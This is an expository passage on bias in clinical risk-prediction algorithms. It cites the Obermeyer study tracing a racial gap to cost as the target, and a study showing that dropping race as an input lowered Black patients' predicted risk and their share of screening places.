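Knowing how a developer built a model also helps explain a fault once outcomes have revealed it. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the racial gap to the choice of cost as the target because they knew what the algorithm predicted. Otherwise, they would have had to guess the cause, and the hospital might have tried to fix the wrong thing.

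But an input that looks discriminatory can benefit the group it appears to disadvantage. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares two versions of a model that predicts health risks, with and without race as an input. The version without race underestimated the risk for Black participants, probably in part because records of family history are less complete for some groups than for others. Black participants made up 74.4 per cent of the half with the highest predicted risk when the model used race, and 66.1 per cent when it did not. If a clinic offered screening to that half, removing race from the model would reduce Black patients' share of places.
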